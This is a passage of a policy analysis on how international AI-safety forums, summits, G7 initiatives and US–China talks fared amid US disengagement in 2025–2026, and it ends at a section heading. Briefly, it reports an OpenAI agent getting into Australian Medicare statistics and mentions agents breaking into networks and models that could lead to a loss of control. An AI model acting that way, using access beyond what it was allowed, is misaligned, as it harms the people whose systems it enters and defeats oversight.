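Institutes need to test models in comparable ways. If one institute gives a model ten attempts at a task and another gives it one, they can report very different abilities for the same model. Testers also need to draw out a model's full abilities, because those who stop too early can mistake a dangerous model for a harmless one.

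Three members also published papers on questions left open in February. Canada's institute argued for being as open as possible about methods while withholding details such as data on chemical weapons or successful jailbreaks. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to ask which decision a test will inform, and whether any result would change it. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, which can behave differently from the models inside them. The members plan to work on agents next.

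By the indicators set out earlier, the Network is surviving well. It meets regularly, its membership is unchanged and it has begun to produce documents. Nobody has to follow the guidance, but it could become influential if evaluators adopt it. Five months is too short to tell.

### Joint tests and the American absence

The Network's members have tested models together three times. In the first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran the same tests on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. The tests covered its general knowledge, its command of several languages and its tendency to invent facts about a text it had been given. Small differences in method led to different scores, the problem that the 2026 guidance addresses.

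Singapore led the second exercise, in early 2025. The participants put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They tested whether the models would help with crimes, reveal private information or produce other forbidden material. Both human reviewers and an AI model judged the answers. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the AI judge was sometimes unreliable.

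The third exercise, later in 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking. The participants used public benchmarks and cared more about how to test agents than about the scores.

The published accounts of the second and third exercises list participants from all ten members except the United States. The lists may be incomplete, and American officials may have helped in ways that the accounts leave out. But the American delegation to the Paris summit in February 2025 also included no staff from the US institute. Together these facts suggest that the United States remained a member but participated less.

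The other nine members could carry on because none of these exercises seems to have needed an unreleased model. The exercises improved the members' methods but gave them no early warning about a new model.

### Whether the narrower task kept the United States in

The Network still listed the United States as a member in July 2026. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* includes continued US membership among federal measures on AI. The Seoul guidance builds on a publication by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that houses CAISI. An American official could therefore defend the Network at home as a way to spread American testing methods.

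The Trump administration had already stayed in for almost eleven months under the old name, which weakens the case that the new name kept the United States in. Membership imposes no duties and costs little, so a government that objects to regulation had no strong reason to leave. The new name may have made a later exit less likely, but no one can observe what would have happened without it.

The members set aside their attempt to agree on which results are dangerous. They had no binding rules to relax, unlike the countries that exempted American companies from the minimum tax. A common view of dangerous results would have been useful later in the year. When Britain warned businesses about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, France and the European Commission had no right to the results behind the warning, although both belonged to the Network.

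The members also did their most sensitive work outside the Network. The British institute and CAISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 as a pair. In September, when the White House asked American companies to hold models back from British testers, the British government dealt directly with Washington and the companies, even though Britain was the Network's coordinator. The Network therefore does poorly at sharing information and handling disputes. It is useful as a professional association for government testers, but its members don't yet rely on it for much else.

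### The summits from Paris to New Delhi

The summit series began moving away from safety before Trump returned to office. The Carnegie Endowment noted in July 2024 that South Korea had dropped "safety" from the title of the Seoul summit and added innovation and inclusion as main subjects. France widened the agenda again in February 2025. EPC's *The Paris Summit* lists five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. President Macron also used the occasion to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI infrastructure.

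The United States and Britain declined to sign any of the three statements issued in Paris, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*. About 60 countries, including China and India, accepted the main one. The American and British objections were nearly opposite. Vice President Vance attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" and warned against working with China, while a British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on governance and did too little about national security. A stronger text might have won over Britain and made the United States even less likely to sign.

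European leaders were also changing their position. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) quotes Macron's promise that Europe would "simplify" its rules and "resynchronize with the rest of the world". The American turn probably encouraged this, but European governments had their own reasons to worry about falling behind, so the United States is not solely to blame for what happened to the summits.

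Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration from India's summit in February 2026, more than had endorsed the declaration of any earlier summit. This time they included the United States and Britain, along with China. Yet the head of the American delegation said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Endorsing the declaration did not contradict that position, because the text was voluntary and dealt mostly with access to AI, its economic uses and its benefits for development. For the same reason, the number of signatures is weak evidence of influence.

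GPD, a campaign group that attended, complained in *The AI Governance Void* (2026) that almost every AI topic appeared somewhere on the programme. It found many conversations valuable but thought the discussions were too scattered to build a coalition behind any one proposal. It also objected to how close the Indian government seemed to the companies whose investment the government wanted.

The promises companies made at the summits better show how the summits' influence has changed. Developers that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 agreed to publish their risk limits by the next summit, in Paris. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published safety frameworks in early February 2025, within days of that meeting. They may have been planning to do so anyway, since competitors such as Anthropic already had such policies and the EU was writing its code of practice. But the timing is the best evidence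 that a summit changed what companies did.

In New Delhi, American and Indian developers promised to share anonymised data on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages. Both steps would be useful, but they don't require a company to hold back a dangerous model, whereas the Seoul commitments did, at least on paper.

Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in 2027. GPD reports that people in New Delhi also mentioned the UN Dialogue, the OECD, the G7 and technical standards bodies as places to make progress on limits for AI. The summits are no longer the only forum for this work, and if the Swiss government wanted to return the summit's focus to safety, it would have to decide whether to risk the United States declining to sign again.

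### The International AI Safety Report

The January 2025 edition had nominees from 30 countries on its advisory panel, and the 2026 edition had nominees from 29. Only the United States dropped out. China, India, Saudi Arabia and Israel were among the countries that stayed.

The loss made little visible difference to the work, since American scientists can contribute whether or not their government nominates anyone. The writers even added two short updates in the autumn of 2025, because a yearly edition was going out of date too quickly. The League of Nations' economic research also continued with American experts and without American membership.

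One drawback is that the US government can now more easily dismiss the findings as other people's work, because its own nominee did not review the report. It is hard to tell how much this matters, because the report recommends no policies and governments can act on its findings without saying so. A very wide range of governments still support the report's common account of the evidence, but there is no clear case of one changing a rule because of it.

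### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025 without a vote, so the United States did not stop them. Its position hardened the next month, when a White House official told the Security Council that his government rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. China and most American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

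The American vote had no practical effect, because the General Assembly decides such questions by majority. Under the WTO's consensus rule, the same objection would have left the panel empty. The two American members did not need their government's support to take their seats.

The panel then published its first report in time for the Dialogue's July meeting, where governments could discuss the evidence but not make binding decisions. That is a modest result for a gathering open to every UN member, though the meeting gave a voice to many states that are absent from the main discussions on AI governance.

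Both bodies have therefore survived so far, but it is too soon to judge their influence. The panel can work without the US government, but like the International AI Safety Report, it has little information beyond what the companies choose to publish.

Funding could become a problem. Secretary of State Rubio said in November that his aims at a G7 meeting were "real accountability" at the UN and an innovation agenda for superintelligence, according to *Рубио привёз на G7 повестку Трампа* (2026). He did not mention the panel, but if accountability means smaller American payments to the UN, new bodies with few staff would be among the easiest to cut.

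### The Council of Europe convention

The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention when it opened in September 2024, under President Biden, but signing alone did not bind the country. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump took office, so the change of administration did not deter them.

The convention takes effect once five parties have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The United States does not have to be one of the five, so it cannot veto the convention by declining to ratify. In this respect the convention is better designed than the original Pacific trade agreement, which could not start without American ratification. But the other governments have been slow, and at the end of 2025, more than a year after the convention opened for signature, it still did not have its five ratifications. The EU already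 has its own AI law, and European governments may see little urgency in a treaty that would add few duties to it.

The United States influenced the convention earlier, during the negotiations. Its delegation wanted the duties to cover public bodies and not private companies. The final text applies fully to governments and lets each state choose how to deal with the private sector. The negotiators made this concession to attract countries outside Europe, much as the International Trade Organization's charter had included exceptions to attract poorer countries. As a result, the convention would put little direct pressure on frontier developers even if the United States ratified it.

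### The G7's general agreements on AI

For a time the G7 looked like the forum where the United States was most willing to agree on AI. At the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the leaders could not approve a general communiqué, but they adopted a statement on AI and prosperity. IAI (2025), an Italian research institute, calls this a "digital exception".

The pattern continued in the first half of 2026, under the French presidency. In the G7 (2026) declaration of 29 May, the digital ministers of all seven countries accepted that people could misuse AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical and biological weapons. They wanted to deal with these risks through a "pro-innovation approach". They also promised to start talks with members of the Network and the OECD on making national methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare. They repeatedly called for "secure, responsible and trustworthy"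 AI, a phrase that leaves out "safe".

The Americans bargained over details. Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* reports that AI's environmental effect was a sticking point, and that the final text treats it only as a matter of energy consumption.

The G7 leaders met in Évian from 15 to 17 June, while the American export order barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. They issued a joint statement on advanced AI and asked financial officials and cybersecurity experts to study its effects. They also discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), which would have addressed the other members' main worry. Three months later the White House asked companies to withhold models from British testers, so any progress the scheme had made did not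 protect Britain, a close ally.

The voluntary reporting system of the Hiroshima process has also grown. Developers answer a common set of questions about how they follow the G7's code of conduct, and the answers are public. The number of organisations taking part rose from 19 in April 2025 to 31 in October 2026 (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). Sixty-nine countries and the EU belong to a group that supports the process. The public answers are some evidence of influence, since they contain information that companies might otherwise have kept private. But companies write their own answers, and they can leave out damaging information or choose not to take part.

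### France's proposal for a high-level group

In September and October 2026 the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, tried to make these general agreements more practical by asking the G7 countries to commit to a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. She told the French Senate in November that the attempt had failed. The United States would not join a statement with the other six and asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. Politico Europe reported her account, and UA.News relayed it in *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026).

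The United States attended the main meeting, held online on 20 October. Afterwards France published a chair's statement, which a host issues on its own authority without committing the other participants. That distinction was easy to miss, and Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* reported the next day that the ministers had agreed to strengthen cooperation and to consider common methods of assessing risk.

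The statement itself is more cautious about the group, judging by the Japanese government's translation, which 春夏冬 describes. It lists the group as one of several options the ministers could consider. It is firmer on the need for G7 members to coordinate how they share information about risks and incidents. It also mentions steps developers could take before a release, and warns of models behaving in unintended ways that could lead to a loss of control. The ministers who met in May did not go that far in the text the United States accepted.

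A White House official told Politico that the French plan was vaguely defined and could create unnecessary bureaucracy. The official pointed instead to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which brings together the US government and industry.

The complaint about vagueness has some merit, because the group has been described in two ways and a government asked to join might reasonably want to know which is meant. Le Hénanff described a group that would test models, which requires laboratories, technical staff and access. The chair's statement describes one that would help existing G7 working groups coordinate, especially during serious, fast-moving events, which officials could do by telephone.

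The complaint about bureaucracy is less convincing. The G7 already has four channels that deal with parts of the problem: one each for digital policy, national cybersecurity agencies, financial supervisors and diplomats working on cyber issues. A small group that connected them might have saved work. The Super Intelligence Force doesn't give the other six countries a substitute for such a group, because it is an American body and they have no seat on it.

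The request to wait may have been sincere. It also resembles the White House's September request to OpenAI and Anthropic. In both cases the American government did not rule out later cooperation, but it asked to go first and gave no public date for finishing.

### Why the other six did not go ahead

Eleven months earlier the G20 had adopted a declaration in Johannesburg despite an American boycott. The other six G7 countries could have announced their own testing group in October but did not. One reason may be habit, since the G7 works by consensus and its members value appearing united. Another is that a declaration is easy to adopt without the United States, whereas a group for testing frontier models would be of little use without access to American ones.

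Incident sharing would have been easier to save than model testing. Canada can tell Japan about an AI agent that broke into a Canadian network without asking Washington, and European law already requires developers to report some incidents to Brussels. The six would have missed incidents known only to American companies or agencies, but they could still have warned one another when they were attacked. The French proposal tied the two tasks together, so incident sharing depended on model testing.

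France chose to continue with its European partners, using its national evaluation institute and the public research institute Inria. On 9 November, the French government also brought together governments and seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, in support of a separate appeal for AI safety.

Days after the White House's objections became public, the foreign ministers of all seven G7 countries met in Paris and issued a joint declaration that dealt partly with AI. They warned that criminals could use it for cyberattacks and called for more attention to security in its governance, according to Haberler's *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi* (2026). The United States was thus still willing to join the others in describing the danger, though it had refused a body to act on it.

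Le Hénanff wanted to resume the talks on the group in December. No agreement had emerged by 3 December, when Canada's AI minister was calling for a new global safety board, as Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports. Time is short because the United States will set the agenda when it takes over the G7 presidency in 2027. As chair of the G20, it has already used an innovation summit it hosted in North Carolina in September to contrast its approach with Europe's AI rules, according to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner, replied that the two sides often end up addressing the same safety concerns.

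Britain will chair the G20 in the same year. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to put AI at the forefront of its discussions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). If the G7 drops the subject under American leadership, the other members can still raise it at the G20, though the United States is a member there too.

### The six forums compared

American opposition did the least damage to forums that used published research and either decided by majority or needed no joint decision. The UN panel started work on time without the United States' vote. The International AI Safety Report lost American backing but kept all its other backers. Opposition did the most damage in the G7, where the proposed group needed both American consent and American models.

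The forums that kept the United States involved did so partly by asking little of it, so its presence is a poor measure of how well they are doing. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration but not the Paris one, which does not show that New Delhi did more for safety. American behaviour does not explain every weakness, either. The Council of Europe convention has progressed slowly even though the other governments could have brought it into force themselves.

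| Forum | US position since January 2025 | Survival | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Still a member, but not named in the accounts of the last two joint tests | Strong: regular meetings and a first guidance document | Some on testing methods, little on access or shared results |
| Summit series | Refused the Paris statements, endorsed the New Delhi declaration | Strong: Switzerland hosts next | Company safety frameworks in early 2025, little since |
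| International AI Safety Report | Stopped backing it in 2026 | Strong: 29 countries remain | A shared account of the evidence, with no clear effect on rules |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Voted against the panel's members | Good so far: first report and first meeting held | Too early to judge |
| Council of Europe convention | Signed in 2024, before the turn | Uncertain: slow ratification | Little on frontier developers |
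| G7 | Joined general texts, refused the high-level group | Strong: frequent meetings, with a US presidency in 2027 | More voluntary reporting by companies, but no joint testing or incident sharing |

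## Whether bilateral and small-group deals replace the forums or prepare for them

Between 1934 and 1945 the United States signed trade agreements with more than two dozen countries, one at a time. These became the basis for the GATT of 1947, so narrow deals can prepare for a wide one. But those agreements contained a clause that extended each benefit to other countries. The US government's recent AI deals with China and with its allies have no known equivalent of that clause, and in August 2026 American officials were drafting a letter that would make partners choose a side.

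### Building blocks and stumbling blocks

In 1991 the economist Jagdish Bhagwati asked whether trade deals among a few countries are "building blocks" or "stumbling blocks" for a deal among all countries. Economists still disagree, because a narrow deal gives some people a reason to want a wider one and others a reason to oppose it.

Suppose Mexico wins duty-free access to the American market. A Brazilian shoemaker loses orders to Mexican competitors and asks the Brazilian government to get the same terms, so more countries may join. But the Mexican shoemaker would lose an advantage if everyone got those terms, and so has a reason to lobby against a wider deal. A small group can also try out a rule before others adopt it, but two groups may adopt rules that are hard to reconcile.

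Research on tariffs supports both sides. Nuno Limão found in 2006 that, in the world trade talks that ended in 1994, the United States cut tariffs less on goods it imported from preferential partners than on other similar goods. Two years later, Antoni Estevadeordal, Caroline Freund and Emanuel Ornelas found that Latin American countries that lowered a tariff for a partner tended to lower it for outsiders too, except in customs unions, whose members share one external tariff. The effect seems to depend on the terms of the deal and on what its larger members want.

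### The 1934 Act and the path to the GATT

Congress passed the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act in June 1934, less than a year after the London conference failed. Secretary of State Cordell Hull had pressed for it. The Act let the president cut any American tariff by up to half in exchange for cuts abroad, without asking Congress to approve each agreement. Congress kept some control by granting this power for only a few years at a time.

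Only two governments negotiated each agreement, but many more benefited because of the most-favoured-nation clause. The United States gave its tariff cuts to every country that did not discriminate against American goods, and its partners promised to treat American goods as well as anyone else's. If the United States agreed with Belgium to cut the duty on lace from 40% to 20%, the duty on Swedish lace would also fall to 20%, even if Sweden had offered nothing. Cuba, which kept special preferences, was the main exception.

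American negotiators limited this free riding by bargaining over each product with the country that supplied most of it. If Belgium sold 70% of the imported lace, for example, most of the benefit of a lower lace tariff went to Belgium, which had made concessions in return. The United States also withheld its tariff cuts from countries that discriminated against its trade, as it did with Germany from 1935.

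Before 1923 the United States generally used a conditional version of the clause, under which a third country could claim a concession only by offering something equivalent. Governments argued over what counted as equivalent, and the unconditional version avoided those disputes.

The GATT's drafters took much of its text from these agreements. Its escape clause, which came from the 1942 agreement with Mexico, let a government suspend a concession if imports seriously harmed a domestic industry. In 1945 Congress allowed the president to halve tariffs again from that year's level, and American negotiators used this power in Geneva in 1947. The 23 countries there still bargained mostly in pairs, but they put the results in one document that gave each concession to all of them.

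The clause was only one cause of the GATT. The process took 13 years and a world war, and by the end the American government wanted a wider system. But because earlier partners had received few exclusive privileges, they had little to lose when others got the same terms. Britain's imperial preferences, by contrast, gave some countries privileged access. The British government fought to keep these preferences, and many survived in the GATT.

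### What a similar clause could do for AI

AI agreements mostly cover the sharing of warnings, methods and access to models, which are harder to extend to everyone than a tariff rate. A single clause would probably not suit all three.

Warnings are the easiest part of a bilateral deal to extend to other states. Two governments could promise that when one warns the other about an AI incident, it will also warn every state whose systems the incident has affected. This takes the sender little extra effort, and the other states need not offer anything in return. The main danger is that a warning might reveal an unfixed flaw, so the sender could withhold technical details until a fix exists.

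Governments can share test methods by publishing them, as the Network already does with some of its guidance. Unreleased models are much harder to share, because every additional tester is another place from which a model could leak. A clause might work that required a host state, if it let one foreign institute test a model, to offer the same terms to any other institute that met the same security standard. The governments would need to write that standard in advance, or they would repeat the old arguments over what was equivalent.

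Such a clause would have done little for Britain in September 2026. It extends existing access to others, so it would mainly help institutes in countries such as Canada or Japan. A host state could still refuse access to everyone.

A host state would also need a reason to accept it. In 1934 the United States got equal treatment for its exports in return. For AI, other governments could offer to accept one another's test results, so American developers would not have to repeat the same test in several countries. But the United States would lose the power to make each state a separate offer. Bargaining theory suggests that this power is one of the main attractions of bilateral deals.

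### The US–China talks before Shenzhen

In May 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not think there would be any AI talks with China if China were ahead. He planned to put American practices and values in place and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. The talks would then be, in a sense, a step toward global rules, though other governments would have had no part in writing them.

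Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Sedensky (2026) explains in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that the system would cover incidents that threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out American controls on chip exports.

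Trump and Xi accepted the idea during Xi's visit that week. Both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, and their published lists of outcomes nearly match. China expected the next exchange "in November 2026", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and the White House expected it "by November".

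The American and Chinese accounts differ on what to call the technology. The White House announced that the two countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout and mentions no such agreement.

In New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to next share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

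The channel was not yet working. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported in the week of the Shenzhen meeting that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

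VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put the agreement in a written statement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That aim is broader and commits neither army to anything specific.

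Bessent's wording was ambiguous, because he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". An agreement covering any decision would bar a drone from choosing its own target, while one covering only major actions might allow it if the strike is small. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. The 2026 understanding may cover much more, but it has no agreed text.

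| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Position after Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September | Scope and operation still unclear |
| Regular dialogue | "SI Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" | Leaders discussed AI on 19 November |
| Testing before release | Bessent expected an exchange of practices | Not in the September list | No reported exchange |
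| Humans in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | General call for human control | No written text |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both sides agreed to use it | Still uses "AI" | Unresolved |

Trump described the result more broadly than Bessent did. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. That same week, he told the APEC summit that he opposed any form of globalist regulation. The two statements are compatible if he objects mainly to rules that other countries help to make.

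The talks have so far continued despite the dispute over chips. On 16 November the US government announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres, and China threatened countermeasures the next day. The leaders met anyway, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The drawback of keeping the subjects apart is that the two governments put off the disputes that cause most of the mistrust. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* calls the trade and investment boards they set up in May "a management device" and notes that the boards do not cover the hardest questions, including AI. The incident channel would be a similar device for AI. It could stop a misunderstanding from getting worse, but it would not settle how either country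 develops or uses the technology.

### The 2025 technology agreements with allies

The United States has agreed on testing in more detail with its allies. It signed a "Technology Prosperity Deal" with Britain on 18 September 2025 and similar agreements with Japan and South Korea on 28 and 29 October. The three deals are not legally binding. They cover AI and other fields such as quantum computing, and each calls for the American testing centre, CAISI, to work with the partner's institute on how to measure and test AI models.

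All three partners, Britain, Japan and South Korea, also belong to the Network. The bilateral agreements link each of them to the United States but not to one another. The three can work together through the Network, so in this respect the agreements add to the forum. American testers could share what they learn from each partner with the wider group, though nothing obliges them to.

The agreements have not been very dependable. In December 2025 the US government put its agreement with Britain on hold over trade disputes, including ones about food standards and Britain's tax on digital services. An agreement this broad can stall over a dispute unrelated to AI safety. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from British testers.

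### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the American-led group on technology supply chains, began in December 2025, almost a year before the signing in San Francisco. Its first members were the United States, Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. The State Department said it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure a country.

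About two dozen countries had joined the group by August 2026, according to *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). Members can invest in one another's AI projects, and the group encourages them to coordinate export controls, but it has no binding rules. A looser group of 35 countries and regions signed an American statement on "AI opportunity" in June.

The ten governments that signed the San Francisco declaration in November 2026 promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology and to protect the ports, power supplies and computer networks that AI supply chains need, VOA reports. All ten take part in Pax Silica, so the declaration created a smaller group within one that was already selective.

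Pax Silica has little to do with model safety, so it cannot replace the Network. Its members could secure all the chips and minerals they need and still not know whether a new model can help someone build a weapon. The group could still weaken other forums if the US government limited its benefits to countries that stayed out of those forums. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau told the June meeting that "we must dispel the myth of AI global governance" developing in the UN and in a planned Chinese organisation, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

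### China's AI organisation and the American letter

That Chinese organisation is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026, and it is based in Shanghai, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reports that it had 38 members a month later. The Chinese government presents it as an independent body for cooperation and global governance, and argues in a related UN paper that every country has the right to choose its own path in digital technology.

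Open-weight models are a large part of what China offers. But the Chinese government has considered restricting foreign access to some of the country's most advanced models, according to Outlook Business' *China Or US?*. If it did, the organisation would lose some of its appeal to countries that cannot build their own models.

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and the Chinese organisation in July. Both sides had reason to want it as a member because it has large reserves of minerals used in advanced chips. It was the only country known to have joined both, which alarmed American officials.

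On 14 August, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement. The draft ruled out combining Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", and its central line was "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing". An American official told Reuters that "you can't have it both ways". The draft did not name China.

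It is not clear whether the US government ever sent the letter. The draft was undated, Reuters could not establish when it would go out, and the State Department declined to comment on leaked documents. No one appears to have publicly confirmed since then that it was sent. The draft is good evidence of what some officials wanted in August but weak evidence of American policy in December.

If the government did send the letter, it would go against the reasoning behind the 1934 agreements, which penalised countries that discriminated against American goods but let partners sign deals with anyone else. The letter would penalise a country for joining a second group. Kazakhstan would lose much of the bargaining power it gets from having two interested buyers, and the two groups would have fewer shared members to help reconcile their rules later.

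The American government has an argument for exclusivity. Pax Silica members may share plans for export controls, and a partner that also works closely with China could pass on the plans or refuse to apply the controls. That risk could justify excluding such a country from sensitive discussions, but it is a weaker reason to object to a partner joining a rival body at all, particularly one that is only months old.

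The vague wording could also discourage governments from joining other forums. "Duplicative initiatives" might include a UN body, especially since Landau had criticised the UN and the Chinese organisation together. But the letter's known targets do not include the Network or the AI summits, and no government is known to have left either because of Pax Silica.

### Why two host states might be enough

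The two host states could address much of the danger by themselves. Their companies develop almost all the leading models, and most of the world's AI computing power is on their territory. If both governments kept AI from launching major attacks autonomously, they would restrain the two countries best able to build systems capable of such attacks.

Two governments can also share secrets that neither would tell more than a hundred others. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says that if an AI agent got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, the government whose company ran the agent would have to convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A direct channel is probably best for that, because a wider meeting would take time to arrange and the other members might know nothing about the incident.

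The Cold War offers an encouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963. Less than two months later, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three negotiated it among themselves but opened it to every state, and more than 100 joined.

That treaty was easier to monitor than an AI agreement would be. An atmospheric nuclear test leaves radioactive material that other countries can detect from a distance. Nobody can tell from abroad whether a person or a program approved a strike, or whether a developer tested a model properly. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher also cited by The Straits Times, considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

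Speed is the least convincing argument for bilateral deals so far. Bessent proposed the incident channel in September, and two months later it was still not working. Larger forums have also been slow, including the Council of Europe with its convention, but the channel needed only the American and Chinese governments to agree.

### What the other countries would miss

Only two governments learn about an incident through a bilateral channel. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare statistics of Australia, which was not part of the US–China talks. Even a working US–China channel would not have required anyone to warn Australia. If an agent broke into Chinese and Brazilian networks on the same day, the Chinese government could hear from Washington, but the Brazilian government would have to wait for the company or the press.

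The two governments may also have little to tell each other. No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. The voluntary accord that leading American companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems but does not require them to notify regulators or set deadlines for doing so. China's government has more power over companies but divides AI oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical staff.

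Other governments could help fill this gap. The European Commission already receives incident reports under the EU's AI Act, so it may know about some incidents that companies are not legally required to report to Washington or Beijing. Both host states therefore have a practical reason to include the Commission, if it can lawfully share the reports.

The two governments could also use help with testing. Delo gives CAISI's annual budget as $15 million, against nearly $90 million for the British institute. Chinese experts with the best technical knowledge often work at private institutes that cannot demand access to companies' models. If the two governments want to exchange good testing practice, much of it may have to come from Britain and the other members of the Network.

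Neither the September announcements nor the reported Shenzhen understanding provides for inspections. This matters much more for the promise on military decisions than for the incident channel, where a government that receives a warning can check its own networks. If one side suspected that the other had broken the promise, the agreement as described would give it no way to find out. Both armies also want to act faster than their opponents. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human could then approve every strike, as the leaders reportedly agreed, but have little real control.

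### Whether the deals would outlast the leaders

The talks depend heavily on Trump and Xi. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that their countries would have no problems while the two of them remained in power, according to The Straits Times. The previous US–China dialogue on AI is a discouraging precedent, because officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but held no second meeting before Biden left office.

The Cold War hotline, by contrast, outlasted the leaders who set it up and first used it. It had dedicated equipment and trained staff at both ends, so officials could keep it running when relations between the leaders were poor. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues similarly that, in the current talks, frequent summits become valuable when they build enough institutional capacity that presidents don't have to settle every dispute.

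The AI channel does not have that capacity yet. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked how the two governments define an "incident" and who would staff each end of the line. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could answer both questions there without agreeing on chips, and could write a definition that other countries can use too.

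## Proposed bodies and what would help them withstand a departure

In the autumn of 2026 governments proposed three kinds of international work on frontier AI: a "technology stability" board, a UN-backed institution and a common framework for evaluating models. An older academic proposal would copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The United States signed neither of the declarations governments issued that autumn, and its president opposes global rules, so supporters of a new body have to plan for American absence from the start.

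### Carney's technology stability board

*Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that by late September 2026 Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney had spoken to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, then met his foreign counterparts. Solomon said Canada was pressing for rules on AI safety and reliability, but when reporters asked whether it was leading the effort, he pointed to domestic legislation. By early December he was publicly calling for a global safety board.

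Carney seems to want the host states to take part. He urged the United States, China and France to "join forces" with Canada on regulation, according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*.

The September accounts described the board's purpose but not its members, voting rule or budget. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018, so the FSB is the best available guide to what he may have in mind.

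### How the Financial Stability Board works

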